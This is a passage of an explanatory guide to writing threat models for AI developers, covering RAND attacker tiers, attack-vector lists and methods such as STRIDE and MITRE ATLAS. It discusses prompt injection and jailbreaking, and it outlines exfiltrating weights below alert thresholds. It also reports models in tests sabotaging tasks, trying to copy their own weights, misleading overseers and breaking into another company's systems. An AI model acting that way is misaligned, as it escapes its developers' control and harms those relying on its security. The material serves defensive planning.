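# Sharing documented threat models with stakeholders to guide security spending at AI developers

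## What a threat model is and who needs to read it

A threat model is a record of what an organisation protects, who might attack it and how, what defences are in place, and what risk remains. The practice comes from the software industry. Adam Shostack's *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008) dates the company's first documented method to 1999. AI developers now write threat models too, because they hold things that competitors, criminals and foreign intelligence services want. The most obvious are model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model. Some defences cost little, but others would change how staff work, travel and talk to each other, and somebody has to decide which are worth having.

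The term "threat model" is used loosely, so two documents with that title may have little in common. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its glossary entry *threat modeling*, defines threat modeling as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attack and the defence of a system, a machine or a piece of data. But *A Guide to Threat Modelling for Developers* (2020), written for ordinary software teams, states that there is no agreed standard for a threat model, and Shostack found people using the phrase for quite different things, from a list of security requirements to a review of a finished design.

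### The basic terms in one example

Suppose an engineering firm gives its staff a chatbot that can search the firm's shared files, which include customer contracts and the payroll. These are assets, meaning anything worth protecting. One definition in NIST's entry for *asset* is "an item of value to stakeholders", and under that definition stakeholders determine the value based on the losses that concern them. A stakeholder is anyone who decides on, pays for, relies on or could suffer from the state of the firm's security. That includes employees, who may value the secrecy of the payroll more than the owner does.

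An adversary is a person, group, state or AI system whose actions could harm an asset. For the engineering firm, it might be a competitor or an employee curious about colleagues' pay. Older definitions leave out AI systems. The Election Assistance Commission's *common cybersecurity terminology* (2017), a US government glossary, lists only individuals, groups, organisations and governments. Developers have begun to add AI systems. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic plans to search its development logs for concerning behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". The chatbot likewise belongs on the firm's list, since it could copy or alter files that nobody asked it to touch.

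An attack vector is one way of reaching an asset. The competitor could steal an employee's password, or send in a document with hidden instructions that the chatbot follows. The curious employee could ask the chatbot for the payroll, if the chatbot's account can open it and the software doesn't check who is asking. Many practitioners would call each of these a "threat", meaning an action that can cause harm, although Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* notes that parts of the security field use that word for the attacker.

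A control is a measure that makes an attack less likely or less harmful. The firm could restrict the chatbot to files that the employee using it is allowed to open, and it could log every file the chatbot reads. The log is a control even though it doesn't stop an attacker, because NIST's entry for *security* includes detection and recovery among protective measures, along with deterrence and prevention.

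Residual risk is the risk that remains after the controls are in place. A competitor with the finance manager's password could still get the payroll out of the chatbot, and someone at the firm must either accept that risk or pay to reduce it. One NIST definition of *residual risk* covers only what is left after the organisation has documented and carried out its responses, so a control that is only planned for next year does not lower the residual risk.

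Finally, security posture means how well the defences as a whole match the threats. NIST's definition covers people and policies as well as hardware and software, and includes the ability to react as the situation changes. If nobody at the firm reads the chatbot's logs, the firm's posture is weaker than its list of controls suggests.

### The four questions

Most current methods for filling in such a record follow four questions that Shostack worked out between 2006 and 2014. He explains their wording in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024).

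The answer to "What are we working on?" sets the document's scope, usually with a diagram. For the chatbot, a sketch would show the staff, the chatbot, the account it runs under, the file store and any outside company that hosts the model. Shostack avoids "What are we building?" because it prompts people to analyse the whole system, including finished parts, where changes are expensive and analysis reopens old decisions. He chose "we" over "you" so that security staff would not sound like visiting consultants.

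The question "What can go wrong?" adds the adversaries and attack vectors, and is deliberately worded without jargon. Shostack observes that executives may not know which technical details lead to the problems they worry about, and that technical staff may find it hard to express what a flaw would mean for the business. A useful entry therefore states both the flaw and its effect on the business. For example, it might say that the chatbot's account can open the payroll, and that if staff read it, the firm will face disputes over pay and perhaps a legal claim.

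The document starts to inform spending when it answers "What are we going to do about it?" Shostack rejects the wording "How are we going to fix that?" because fixing is only one option. The firm could mitigate the risk with access checks, eliminate it by moving the payroll out of the shared files, transfer part of it to an insurer, or accept it. The document should also record decisions not to act and the reasons for them. According to Tufts University's *Overview of Threat Modeling*, a typical exercise produces a prioritised list of security improvements as well as the model, and a budget holder can work from that list.

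The question "Did we do a good job?" is a check on the answers to the other three. At its simplest, the team confirms that it has a diagram, found threats, filed tasks and fixed the problems. Over a longer period, Shostack would look at whether hired testers, outside bug hunters and incident reports turn up fewer or less severe flaws. In the *Threat Modeling Manifesto*, by Braiterman, Shostack, Marcil and colleagues, the question is instead whether the job was "good enough", which suits beginners but, in Shostack's view, draws attention away from the long term. *A Guide to Threat Modelling for Developers* leaves the question out of its basic structure, on the grounds that teams working in short cycles improve as they go. That may be enough for a software team, but anyone who has to justify a security budget needs the question, because the other three produce no evidence that the money achieved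 anything. That evidence is hard to get. In 2008 Shostack claimed only that Microsoft's methods were useful, not that they were the right ones, and he listed the measurement of threat models among the open research problems.

### Attacks on the developer and misuse of its models

AI developers use "threat model" in two senses. It can describe attacks on the developer's own systems, such as stealing weights or bribing an engineer. It can also describe harm that a model could do or help someone else do, such as making a biological weapon. Security budgets pay mainly for defence against attacks on the developer, but much of what developers publish as threat models is about harm from models.

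Anthropic's policy defines threat models as "the specific ways that models might pose threats". OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. The framework develops threat models for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control over a model. In a separate chapter on protecting model weights, training data and customer data, OpenAI commits to a "risk-based approach to allocate resources effectively".

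Outside reviewers have found the same division. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer's framework half marks for third-party validation of its risk models. The developer expected outsiders to validate the threat modelling behind its security standards, but the reviewers also wanted outside validation of its account of how its models could cause harm.

The two senses overlap when a thief could use stolen weights to do damage. A misuse analysis indicates how much harm the theft could cause, and a security analysis indicates how likely the theft is. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic wants a strong argument that, if a model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel biological or chemical weapons, neither use of the product nor theft of the weights would make catastrophe significantly more likely. It expects that meeting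 this standard would require roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, a US research organisation. A security team that never sees the misuse analysis can therefore badly underestimate the harm a theft could cause.

### Who reads it, and to decide what

| Reader | Decision | What the reader needs from the threat model |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | What to change in the system they are building | Attack vectors, with a remedy for each |
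| Security chief | Which controls to propose, and in what order | The whole record, including its gaps |
| Executives | How much money and staff time to spend, and how much inconvenience to impose | Possible losses, cost of controls, residual risk |
| Board | Whether to accept the risk that executives propose to carry | The largest losses and the residual risk |
| Investors | Whether to invest, and on what terms | Threats to the assets that give the company its value |
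| Cloud suppliers | Which protections to provide in their data centres | The split of duties between supplier and developer |
| Customers | Which data to entrust to the developer | Threats to customer data and the controls against them |
| Rival developers | Whether to change their own defences | Attack vectors that others have seen in use |
| Governments | What to require of developers, and when to help them | State adversaries and possible harm to the public |
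| Outside assessors | Whether the developer's statements about its security are true | Evidence that the controls exist and work |

Engineers have the longest record of reading threat models. In *How we threat model* (2020), the software-hosting company GitHub says that after each threat modelling session, its security team creates a tracked task for each improvement and sends participants a summary. GitHub found that as the practice spread, teams began to consult security staff while designing a system, before anyone had written code. GitHub is describing its own programme and gives no figures, but the mechanism is plausible. According to *A Guide to Threat Modelling for Developers*, security fixes may never happen when product owners and managers are absent from the sessions, because too few people understand the value of the fixes.

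The ten readers need more than one version of the threat model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends a common foundation with extensions for particular settings, since AI labs, enterprises and government agencies have different needs. Secrecy is another reason for separate versions. Anthropic removes details from its public Frontier Safety Roadmap, a statement of its safety and security goals, partly to avoid informing attackers about its current protections. The full text goes to all full-time employees, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. Since April 2026, the trust can also request outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. Kohnfelder and Shostack (2025) favor much more openness, arguing in *Publish Your Threat Models!* that the benefits of publication far outweigh the dangers.

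Rival AI developers have reason to read each other's threat models because they face many of the same attackers. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes a US centre through which AI developers, data centre operators and national security agencies would exchange threat intelligence, so that each company could learn from attacks on the others.

### RAND's argument for a shared understanding

A developer that loses the weights of a dangerous model may hurt people who have never heard of the developer, whereas an engineering firm that misjudges the risk to its payroll hurts itself, its staff and perhaps some customers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) bases its case for wider communication on this difference.

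RAND accepts that organisations develop their own threat models, and "rightfully so", because they hold information they cannot effectively or responsibly share with outsiders. When a company's responsibility extends beyond its own financial interests, however, the idiosyncratic view of a single security team can have consequences far outside the company, and policymakers need to be able to discuss the company's risk management in substance. Several developers have promised to match their safeguards to their models' capabilities. RAND argues that such a promise means little to outsiders unless the company and the relevant stakeholders share an understanding of how its security measures translate into actual security.

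This argument rests on reasoning rather than measurement, but RAND's research gives some support to the worry about idiosyncratic views. RAND's study sorts attackers into five tiers and catalogues 38 attack vectors. For it, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The experts' estimates differed most on what the most capable attackers can do, and RAND reports that even some senior security experts don't know about certain offensive tools or presume them infeasible. A developer that relies on one team's judgement is therefore most exposed to misjudging the attackers that matter most to the public.

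A company can share its threat model with a government official or an assessor in confidence, so the argument for sharing does not require publication. A common scale of security levels, such as RAND's, also lets people compare defences without seeing every detail of them.

RAND returned to the argument in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which quotes the 2024 goal of a shared understanding and calls its own goal "one and the same". The report covers the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. These insights are harder to guard than weights, since they sit in code, documents and people's heads and can leak in a casual conversation. The report's framework describes the security posture an organisation would probably need to protect a given insight against an adversary of a given capability. The organisation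 has to specify the insight and the adversary itself, both of which are entries in its threat model, and judge whether the protection is worth the cost.

### From a document to fewer losses

Writing threat models and giving them to stakeholders is meant to improve understanding, which should lead to better spending and therefore fewer or smaller losses, but any of these steps can fail.

The *Threat Modeling Manifesto* says that dialogue creates a common understanding and documents record it. If so, a board member who receives the document but took no part in the discussion may get little from it. Documentation can also take effort away from the defences. *A Guide to Threat Modelling for Developers* describes teams that used up their budget on elaborate diagrams and then failed to make the software changes that would have reduced the risk.

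People who understand a threat equally well may still disagree about whether to pay to stop it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and found that the costliest measures were highly controversial. Neither those who stressed the need for strong security nor those who stressed its cost generally denied the other's point. They disagreed about whether the benefit justified the disruption in a particular organisation, and settling that requires some estimate of probability and loss as well as a description of the threat.

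The link from spending to losses is the hardest to observe. RAND says that most advanced, persistent intruders remain in a system for years before anyone discovers them, and that publicly known attacks are only a subset of those that take place. If a developer has recorded no theft of its weights, its spending may have worked, or it may not have detected a theft yet.

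## Writing the threat model of an AI developer

*Threat Modeling with ATT&CK* (Schechter, Ballard and colleagues, 2024) sets out a procedure for MITRE, a US non-profit that does security research for the government. An AI developer can follow it with few changes. Before listing any attacks, the security team reads the existing policies, network plans and recovery plans, and identifies the colleagues it needs by asking whom it would call in a crisis. Those colleagues meet at least twice, at the start to agree on the scope and near the end to correct the draft. In between, the team lists the assets, chooses the adversaries, traces the attack vectors, and records the controls and the residual risk. Every entry needs an owner, a list of assumptions and a review date.

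### Scope and assets

The scope states which systems and kinds of harm the threat model covers. Security staff usually sort harm into loss of confidentiality (someone reads or copies an asset), integrity (someone alters it) and availability (nobody can use it). RAND's 2024 study covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, so it excludes, for instance, the poisoning of training data. A developer that adopts RAND's list unchanged therefore has no entry for an attacker who plants a flaw in its next model. That may be a sensible limit for a first version, provided the developer writes it down.

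Weights also need different protection in different places. RAND looked at training, research, internal use, public online services, and installations on customers' premises. A threat model entry written for the public service may not fit the research cluster, where staff may need more direct access to the model.

*Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) offers a checklist of eight types of asset for the asset list. Datasets, model parameters (which include the weights), inputs and outputs are the obvious ones. The other four are easier to forget: details about an output, such as confidence scores; hyperparameters, the settings that govern a model's design and training; the criteria for testing and monitoring a model; and the results of those tests. Test results belong on the list because an attacker can use them to learn where a model fails.

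Three Intel employees wrote the checklist for product teams, and it has no category for know-how that exists only in researchers' heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues fill that gap. They divide algorithmic insights into techniques for training a model, improving it after training, and running it. For each insight, a developer should ask how complex it is, who needs it, where it exists, and whether outsiders could infer it from the product's behaviour. An insight's value to a thief depends on how easily it carries over to other models and how soon rivals will find it on their own.

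Schechter and colleagues identify critical assets by asking which components several processes share and what would stop working if each component went offline. The second question works poorly for model weights, because a thief who copies them leaves the original running. A better question for secret assets is what someone could do with a copy.

### Five tiers of adversary

RAND defines its five attacker tiers, which it calls operational capacity or OC, by what a single operation can draw on.

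| Tier | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure, no access | Criminal groups, industrial spies; also insiders, who have access but fewer resources |
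| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, state resources such as legal cover | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

The tiers rate operations, so one intelligence agency can appear in two of them. RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, whereas OC5 covers only a handful. To choose between the two tiers, a developer therefore has to judge how badly a state wants its models. The attacker's budget it must expect is a hundred times larger at OC5 than at OC4. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) covers only OC5.

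An entry marked "OC3" should also say whether it means criminal groups, insiders or both. RAND put the two together because robust defence against either takes a similar investment, but the measures overlap only partly. For example, two-person approval limits a disgruntled researcher, while fast software updates mostly hinder outsiders.

The headcounts are a proxy for capability. An amateur with strong AI agents may be able to do what once took a team of professionals, in which case the developer should place that amateur in the higher tier, whatever the budget. The tiers leave out motive. *Cyber Threat Modeling* (Bodeau, McCollum and Fox, 2018), a survey for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes adversaries by intent and choice of target as well as capability. Intent affects which controls help, because a thief who wants to use the weights will try to stay unnoticed, while an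 extortionist will eventually make contact.

### The developer's own models as insiders

The argument for listing a developer's own models among its adversaries starts with how governments define an insider. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum for the US government, reduces the official definitions to authorised access and an action that can do damage. These definitions cover careless employees as well as malicious ones. An AI agent that can read the code base and start training runs has authorised access, and it can do damage by mistake.

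According to Pistillo and colleagues, models in tests have also sabotaged tasks, tried to copy their own weights elsewhere and misled the people overseeing them. The memorandum cautions that a model that behaves this way in an adversarial test will not necessarily do so in use. In July 2026, however, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* (2026) uses the case to argue for limiting and monitoring agents as insiders.

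An agent might do harm because an attacker planted instructions in a document it reads, because it misunderstood a request, or because training gave it a goal that nobody intended. The developer can write the entry without deciding which cause is most likely, because some controls help in every case. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends giving an agent only the access it needs and requiring human confirmation before irreversible actions. In its roadmap, Google DeepMind (2026) treats untrusted agents as potential insider threats and grants them permissions step by step, according to their verified behaviour.

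Insider programmes written for people may not cover AI models, since most of the official definitions of an insider that Pistillo and colleagues examined refer to "a person" or to personnel. The researchers propose adapting the existing measures by testing each model in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls that limit the damage if it evades the tests and the monitoring.

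RAND's tiers also fit an AI insider badly. The human insider in OC3 has good access but few resources, whereas a developer may run thousands of copies of a capable model. The forum discussion *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* similarly argues that AI insiders need broad access, as employees do, and can outnumber the defenders, as outside attackers can. An entry for an AI agent should therefore record what the agent can access and how many copies run at once.

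### Attack vectors against weights and know-how

RAND's 2024 study lists 38 attack vectors against model weights, and the 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues lists 44 against algorithmic insights. Both group them into the same nine categories.

| Category | Against weights (2024) | Against insights (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4, such as attacks on software that nobody has updated, or on flaws the vendor does not know about | 3, such as attacks on reported flaws without a full fix |
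| Compromising existing credentials | 4, such as tricking staff or cracking passwords | 3, such as using exposed passwords |
| Undermining the access control system | 4, such as hidden backdoors in security products | 2, such as flaws in the login check |
| Bypassing access control | 3, such as wrong settings or a forgotten second copy | 2, the same two examples |
| AI-specific vectors | 5, such as rebuilding a model from its answers, or prompts that make it run code | 5, such as poisoned training data that makes a model leak secrets, or leaks through coding assistants |
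| Human intelligence | 5, such as bribes or planted job candidates | 7, such as drawing out secrets in conversation, or approaching former employees |
| Difficult access to data or networks | 3, such as wiretaps or reading a machine's radio emissions | 9, such as surveillance of offices or capturing reflections of a screen |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7, such as a hidden device or an armed break-in | 9, such as looking over someone's shoulder |
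| Supply chain attacks | 3, such as tampering with code that the developer uses | 4, such as a front company that poses as a supplier |

The newer list has fewer vectors that involve computers and more that involve people and places. The first four categories, which cover ordinary hacking, shrink from 15 vectors to 10, while human intelligence, surveillance and physical access grow from 15 to 25. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues present six vectors as specific to insights, but the newer list also lacks some of the older list's entries, such as a separate one for password cracking. A developer that holds both kinds of asset should therefore work through both lists.

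RAND included an attack vector only if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely, or if several experts testified that attacks had happened in secret. Some of the tools are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. RAND's experts scored how feasible each vector is for each tier. Neither list is complete, and a real attack usually combines several vectors.

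Know-how is harder to protect than weights, for reasons that affect how an author writes the entries. Weights take up terabytes, so stealing them means moving a great deal of data, and most uses of a model don't require anyone to read the full file. A developer can therefore keep the weights on a few servers behind an interface that resists copying. An insight may fit into a few sentences, and many employees need it for their work. Even the most valuable insights can be this short. For example, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could have leaked in an overheard phone call.

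A thief can use stolen weights at once, but still needs computing power, data and engineers to use a stolen training method. When writing an entry for a training method or other insight, the developer should therefore consider whether the adversary could use it or would have to sell it.

### Methods for finding threats

A list such as RAND's is a starting point, but a team still has to work out how each attack would unfold in its own systems. The methods for doing this differ in what they reveal.

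STRIDE, developed at Microsoft, is the most common threat modeling method. Its name stands for six categories of threat: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering (altering data or code), repudiation (denying an action that nobody can prove), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). The team draws a data flow diagram, which shows the users, programs and data stores and what passes between them, and asks which categories apply to each part. This gives even coverage of the diagram but takes a lot of time. An evaluation cited in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that analysts using STRIDE tend to miss threats. STRIDE is also a poor guide to leaks of know-how, because a data flow diagram does not show things like conversations at conferences.

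The six categories also need adapting for AI. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) counts contaminating the training data as tampering, and jailbreaking (prompting a model to ignore its restrictions) as elevation of privilege. The team marks where data enters or leaves a model whose behaviour it cannot fully predict, and applies the categories at those points.

Threat modeling methods adapted for AI still miss some threats. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tried three methods for generative AI on a small firm's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. They compared the results with ten risks listed by OWASP, a community of security practitioners, nine of which applied to the system. A method based on STRIDE found threats under three of the nine and missed prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. The other two found threats under four. None of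 the three methods found threats from bought-in models and software, or from giving an AI system more power than it needs. A test on one system is limited evidence, but both omissions matter to an AI developer, which depends on a lot of outside code and gives its agents wide access.

An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal, such as obtaining a copy of the weights, and branches into ways of reaching it. An OR joins the branches when any one of them is enough. For example, the attacker could log in as a researcher, bribe an administrator or break into the data centre. An AND joins steps when the attacker needs all of them. To steal weights with a researcher's login, the attacker must obtain the login, reach an account that can read the weights and move the files out unnoticed. Blocking any one of those steps blocks the whole branch, so an AND is often the cheapest place for a control,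 whereas blocking one branch of an OR leaves the others open. The method's weakness is that the tree contains only the attacks the team thought of.

MITRE's catalogues reduce that dependence on imagination. ATT&CK describes techniques that attackers have used against ordinary computer systems. ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems, including some that only researchers have carried out. The May 2026 release of ATLAS groups roughly 101 techniques under 16 tactics, or stages of an attack, according to *MITRE ATLAS*, a guide from the training company CyberDefenders. Two of the tactics are specific to AI: gaining access to a model, and preparing an attack on it, for instance by practising on a substitute model.

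ATLAS has grown quickly to cover agents. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from one project, and a move to monthly releases. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) also mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an agent that acts without continuous human oversight, to find the techniques attackers depend on. A control against one of these techniques can stop several attacks, so the mapping is useful for setting priorities.

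The catalogues are weakest on secret attacks. Schechter and colleagues give a feasible attack high priority if it has happened and medium priority if it has not. This ranking can mislead a developer worried about OC4 or OC5, because many state operations never become public. RAND drew on both catalogues but did not organise its own list around them, partly to focus on weight theft and partly to spare readers outside the security industry the extra terminology.

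A team using a catalogue checks whether each attack would work on the product. In Intel's asset-centric method, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues instead take each weakness and ask what it would let an attacker do to each asset. They define nine possible answers. Four are degrees of reading, from seeing the whole asset to seeing only how often the system uses it. Four are degrees of writing, and the ninth is blocking access.

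An attacker who can rewrite the description of an AI agent's tool can add text to the agent's input without seeing the rest of it, because the agent reads the description along with the user's request. The method's term for this ability is "contribute", and it is enough for prompt injection. When somebody publishes a new attack that needs the same ability, the team already knows that its product is exposed. The method also suits products with parts from outside suppliers, because the team writes down and justifies what it assumes about each part. It covers only weaknesses in hardware, software and AI, so bribery and extortion need separate treatment.

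Several comparisons of methods for agent systems appeared in 2026, but none is conclusive. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats that arise when agents work together. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative came first with 65.3% coverage. The paper also reports that no framework covers a majority of any one category of threat, so the score cannot mean that OWASP deals with two-thirds of the problem. The researchers used generative AI to draft the threats, and one certified professional did the first review. The list is still a useful source of ideas, such as the threat of agents sending a person so many approval requests that the person stops reading them.

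The Frontier Model Forum's brief on agents describes what practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside. A developer can quickly check a single agent for all three. Removing any one of them makes it much harder for an attacker to steal data through the agent.

None of these methods covers every threat an AI developer faces. A developer could reasonably combine them by taking the vectors from RAND's lists, which include people and buildings, and drawing an attack tree for each of its most valuable assets. It could then use ATLAS and the asset-centric method to add attacks on models and agents.

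### One complete entry

The entry below is for an imaginary developer. Its controls follow the Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices*, which recommends using login methods that resist phishing, limiting access to what each job requires, monitoring for unusual behaviour, and requiring two or more administrators to cooperate on critical tasks.

| Field | Entry | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
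| Threat and scope | Theft of model weights from the research cluster through stolen staff credentials. Excludes the public service. | Both |
| Asset | Final weights of our strongest model, 2 terabytes, on the cluster's storage servers | Both |
| Harm | The thief could run the model without our safeguards or monitoring, and we could not recall the copy. | Budget holder |
| Adversary | OC3, a criminal group or industrial spies, with no help from an insider | Both |
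| Attack path | (1) A researcher opens an infected file. (2) The attacker copies the session token, which proves that the researcher has already logged in. (3) A service account with excessive rights gives the attacker read access to the weights. (4) The attacker copies the files out in small parts. | Engineer |
| Controls in place | Phishing-resistant login for all staff; 25 people with read access; an alert when an account copies more than 50 gigabytes in a day. Last test: 12 October 2026. | Engineer; a one-line summary for the budget holder |
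| Planned control | Two-person approval for every export of weights | Both |
| Residual risk | The login check does not stop a stolen session token. A thief who stays just under the alert limit could copy everything in about 40 days. | Both |
| Likelihood and loss | No estimate yet. The risk analyst will supply one by 15 January 2027. | Budget holder |
| Decision and cost | Fund two-person approval: two engineers for three months, and a delay of about an hour for each export | Budget holder |
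| Owner | The head of research infrastructure owns the risk. The head of the identity team maintains the controls. | Both |
| Assumptions | No copies exist on laptops. The thief needs all 2 terabytes. Our list of service accounts is complete. | Both |
| Review | 1 March 2027, or at once after a new model, a change of cloud supplier or a related incident | Both |
| Technical records | Links to the data flow diagram, access rules, log searches and tasks | Engineer |

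Budget holders can decide on spending without the attack path or the technical records, and engineers can do their work without the loss estimate, although it helps them to know why the task matters. Both groups need the assumptions, because a false assumption can affect the spending decision and the design.

The 40 days in the residual risk come from dividing 2,000 gigabytes by the alert limit of 50 gigabytes a day. An OC3 operation can last several months, so the thief has enough time. The estimate depends most on the assumption that the thief needs the full copy. A compressed copy a quarter of the size would take only 10 days. An alert limit of 5 gigabytes a day would stretch the full copy to 400 days, longer than an OC3 operation, but it would set off many more false alarms.

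Two-person approval has its own row because it does not exist yet, and listing it among the controls would make readers think the weights are safer than they are. The missing estimate has a name and a date beside it, which is more honest than a made-up number.

### Machine-readable formats

If a team stores its threat model as structured data, software can search it and check it for gaps. MITRE already distributes ATLAS as a structured text file. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), the file now includes a grade for the evidence behind each technique, so a team can separate attacks that have worked only in research from those with stronger evidence. Teams can exchange descriptions of attackers and their methods in STIX, a format that Bodeau and colleagues include among the frameworks for sharing threat information. Schechter and colleagues recommend MITRE's Attack Flow Builder for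 attack trees.

These formats describe attacks, so a developer has to add its own fields for owners, residual risk and decisions. A simple arrangement is to keep each entry in its own text file, with the fields of the table above as labels, in the same repository as the system's code. A script can then reject entries that have no owner, list entries past their review date, and produce the budget holder's version by leaving out the engineer's rows.

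Automation may eventually help with the diagrams. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues propose that tools which extract data flow diagrams from source code should also read the lists of outside components that a program uses. That would address the supply chain gap in their test, but these tools would still miss threats that don't appear in code, such as a competitor trying to recruit a researcher.

### Common failures

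One of the most common faults in a threat model, an entry with no owner, is easy to spot in the finished document. Without an owner, nobody is responsible for noticing that a planned control was never put in place. Seven developers at the firm in Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues' study answered a survey about the three methods, and their requests included clear ownership, templates and a link to their task tracker. They had read a summary of the methods but hadn't used them, so the survey is evidence of what developers want but not of what works. The sample entry names separate owners for the risk and the controls because the person who maintains a login system rarely has the authority to accept the risk of losing a model.

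Unstated assumptions make a threat model harder to update when circumstances change. For example, a developer that trains on a purchased dataset may assume that the supplier checked the data for tampering. If the threat model records this assumption, the developer can quickly find the entries to review after a breach at the supplier. Otherwise, someone has to reread the whole document, or the affected entries go unreviewed.

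Each attack in the threat model needs a named asset beside it. If the team cannot name one, the attack probably does not belong in the document. A team can easily copy 38 vectors from RAND or 101 techniques from ATLAS, and the list may look impressive, but without assets it gives a budget holder no reason to pay for one defence before another.

An outdated diagram is worse than none if engineers still rely on it. If the team drew it before an AI agent gained access to the storage servers, for example, anyone relying on it will overlook the agent. According to a study that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite, written descriptions can be more useful than diagrams for checking whether an analysis is complete, so a small team may do better with a short, accurate text. A team that keeps a diagram can require engineers to update it with any change that opens a new path to an asset, so that whoever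 gives the agent access also adds the agent to the diagram.

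## Estimating how likely and how costly each threat is

A finished threat model may list dozens of threats, and each can look urgent on its own. A budget holder who can afford five controls needs to compare the threats by estimating how likely each attack is and how much it would cost. The estimates should come after the search for threats is complete. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Focus on high priority threats(?)* warns that teams told to concentrate on important threats may list whatever comes to mind first, stop once the repair budget seems full, and never return to the threats they ignored.

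### Expected annual loss

The simplest common measure is expected annual loss, the yearly probability of an event multiplied by the loss it would cause. The table applies it to an invented AI developer, using invented figures throughout.

| Threat | Yearly probability | Loss | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Criminals steal model weights with staff credentials | 10% | $400 million | $40 million |
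| B. An insider working for a state copies the weights | 4% | $1,000 million | $40 million |
| C. An attacker tampers with training through a software supplier | 5% | $300 million | $15 million |
| D. An agent product exposes customer data | 30% | $20 million | $6 million |
| All four | | | $101 million |

The total is useful to compare with the cost of defences, but it is a poor forecast of next year's losses. If the four threats are independent, the developer has a 57% chance of losing nothing to them next year, a 14% chance of losing $400 million or more, and a 4% chance of losing $1 billion or more.

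Threats A and B have the same expected annual loss, but a board may reasonably worry more about B, because a company that could survive losing $400 million might not survive losing $1 billion. Some events may not belong in this calculation. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes research that favours firm guarantees against categorically unacceptable events and probabilities for everything else. A developer could classify the theft of a model that helps people make biological weapons as unacceptable and set a fixed security requirement for it.

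The loss figure also needs a definition. In the table, it covers only what the developer would lose. If a model's weights are stolen, that includes losses from things like rivals catching up, customers leaving, legal claims and the investigation. It doesn't include the cost of training the model, because the developer still has the original. Harm to the public needs its own figure, since a company that leaves it out will spend too little on the threats that matter most to everyone else.

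### Why risk matrices can rank threats wrongly

Many organisations rate each threat's likelihood and impact as high, medium or low instead of using numbers, then look up its priority in a coloured grid called a risk matrix. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analysed these grids mathematically and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, for example less than 10%. Very different risks can get the same rating, and a smaller risk can get a higher rating than a larger one.

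Threats with the same expected loss lie along a curve, because halving a threat's probability offsets doubling its loss. The cells of a risk matrix have straight edges, so no colouring of the cells can follow that curve.

Cox then worked out how best to colour a risk matrix. Eight to Late's blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains his three conditions. Every risk in a red cell must be larger than every risk in a green cell. As probability and impact both rise steadily, the colour must not jump straight from green to red. Equal risks must get the same colour, at least at the extremes. For a three-by-three matrix with three colours, only one scheme meets all three conditions: the lowest row and column are green, the cell where both ratings are high is red, and the rest are yellow.

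Suppose the invented developer uses that scheme. It rates a likelihood as low below 5% and high above 20%, and a loss as low below $50 million and high above $500 million.

| Threat | Likelihood | Loss | Colour | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Medium | Medium | Yellow | $40 million |
| B | Low | High | Green | $40 million |
| C | Medium | Medium | Yellow | $15 million |
| D | High | Low | Green | $6 million |

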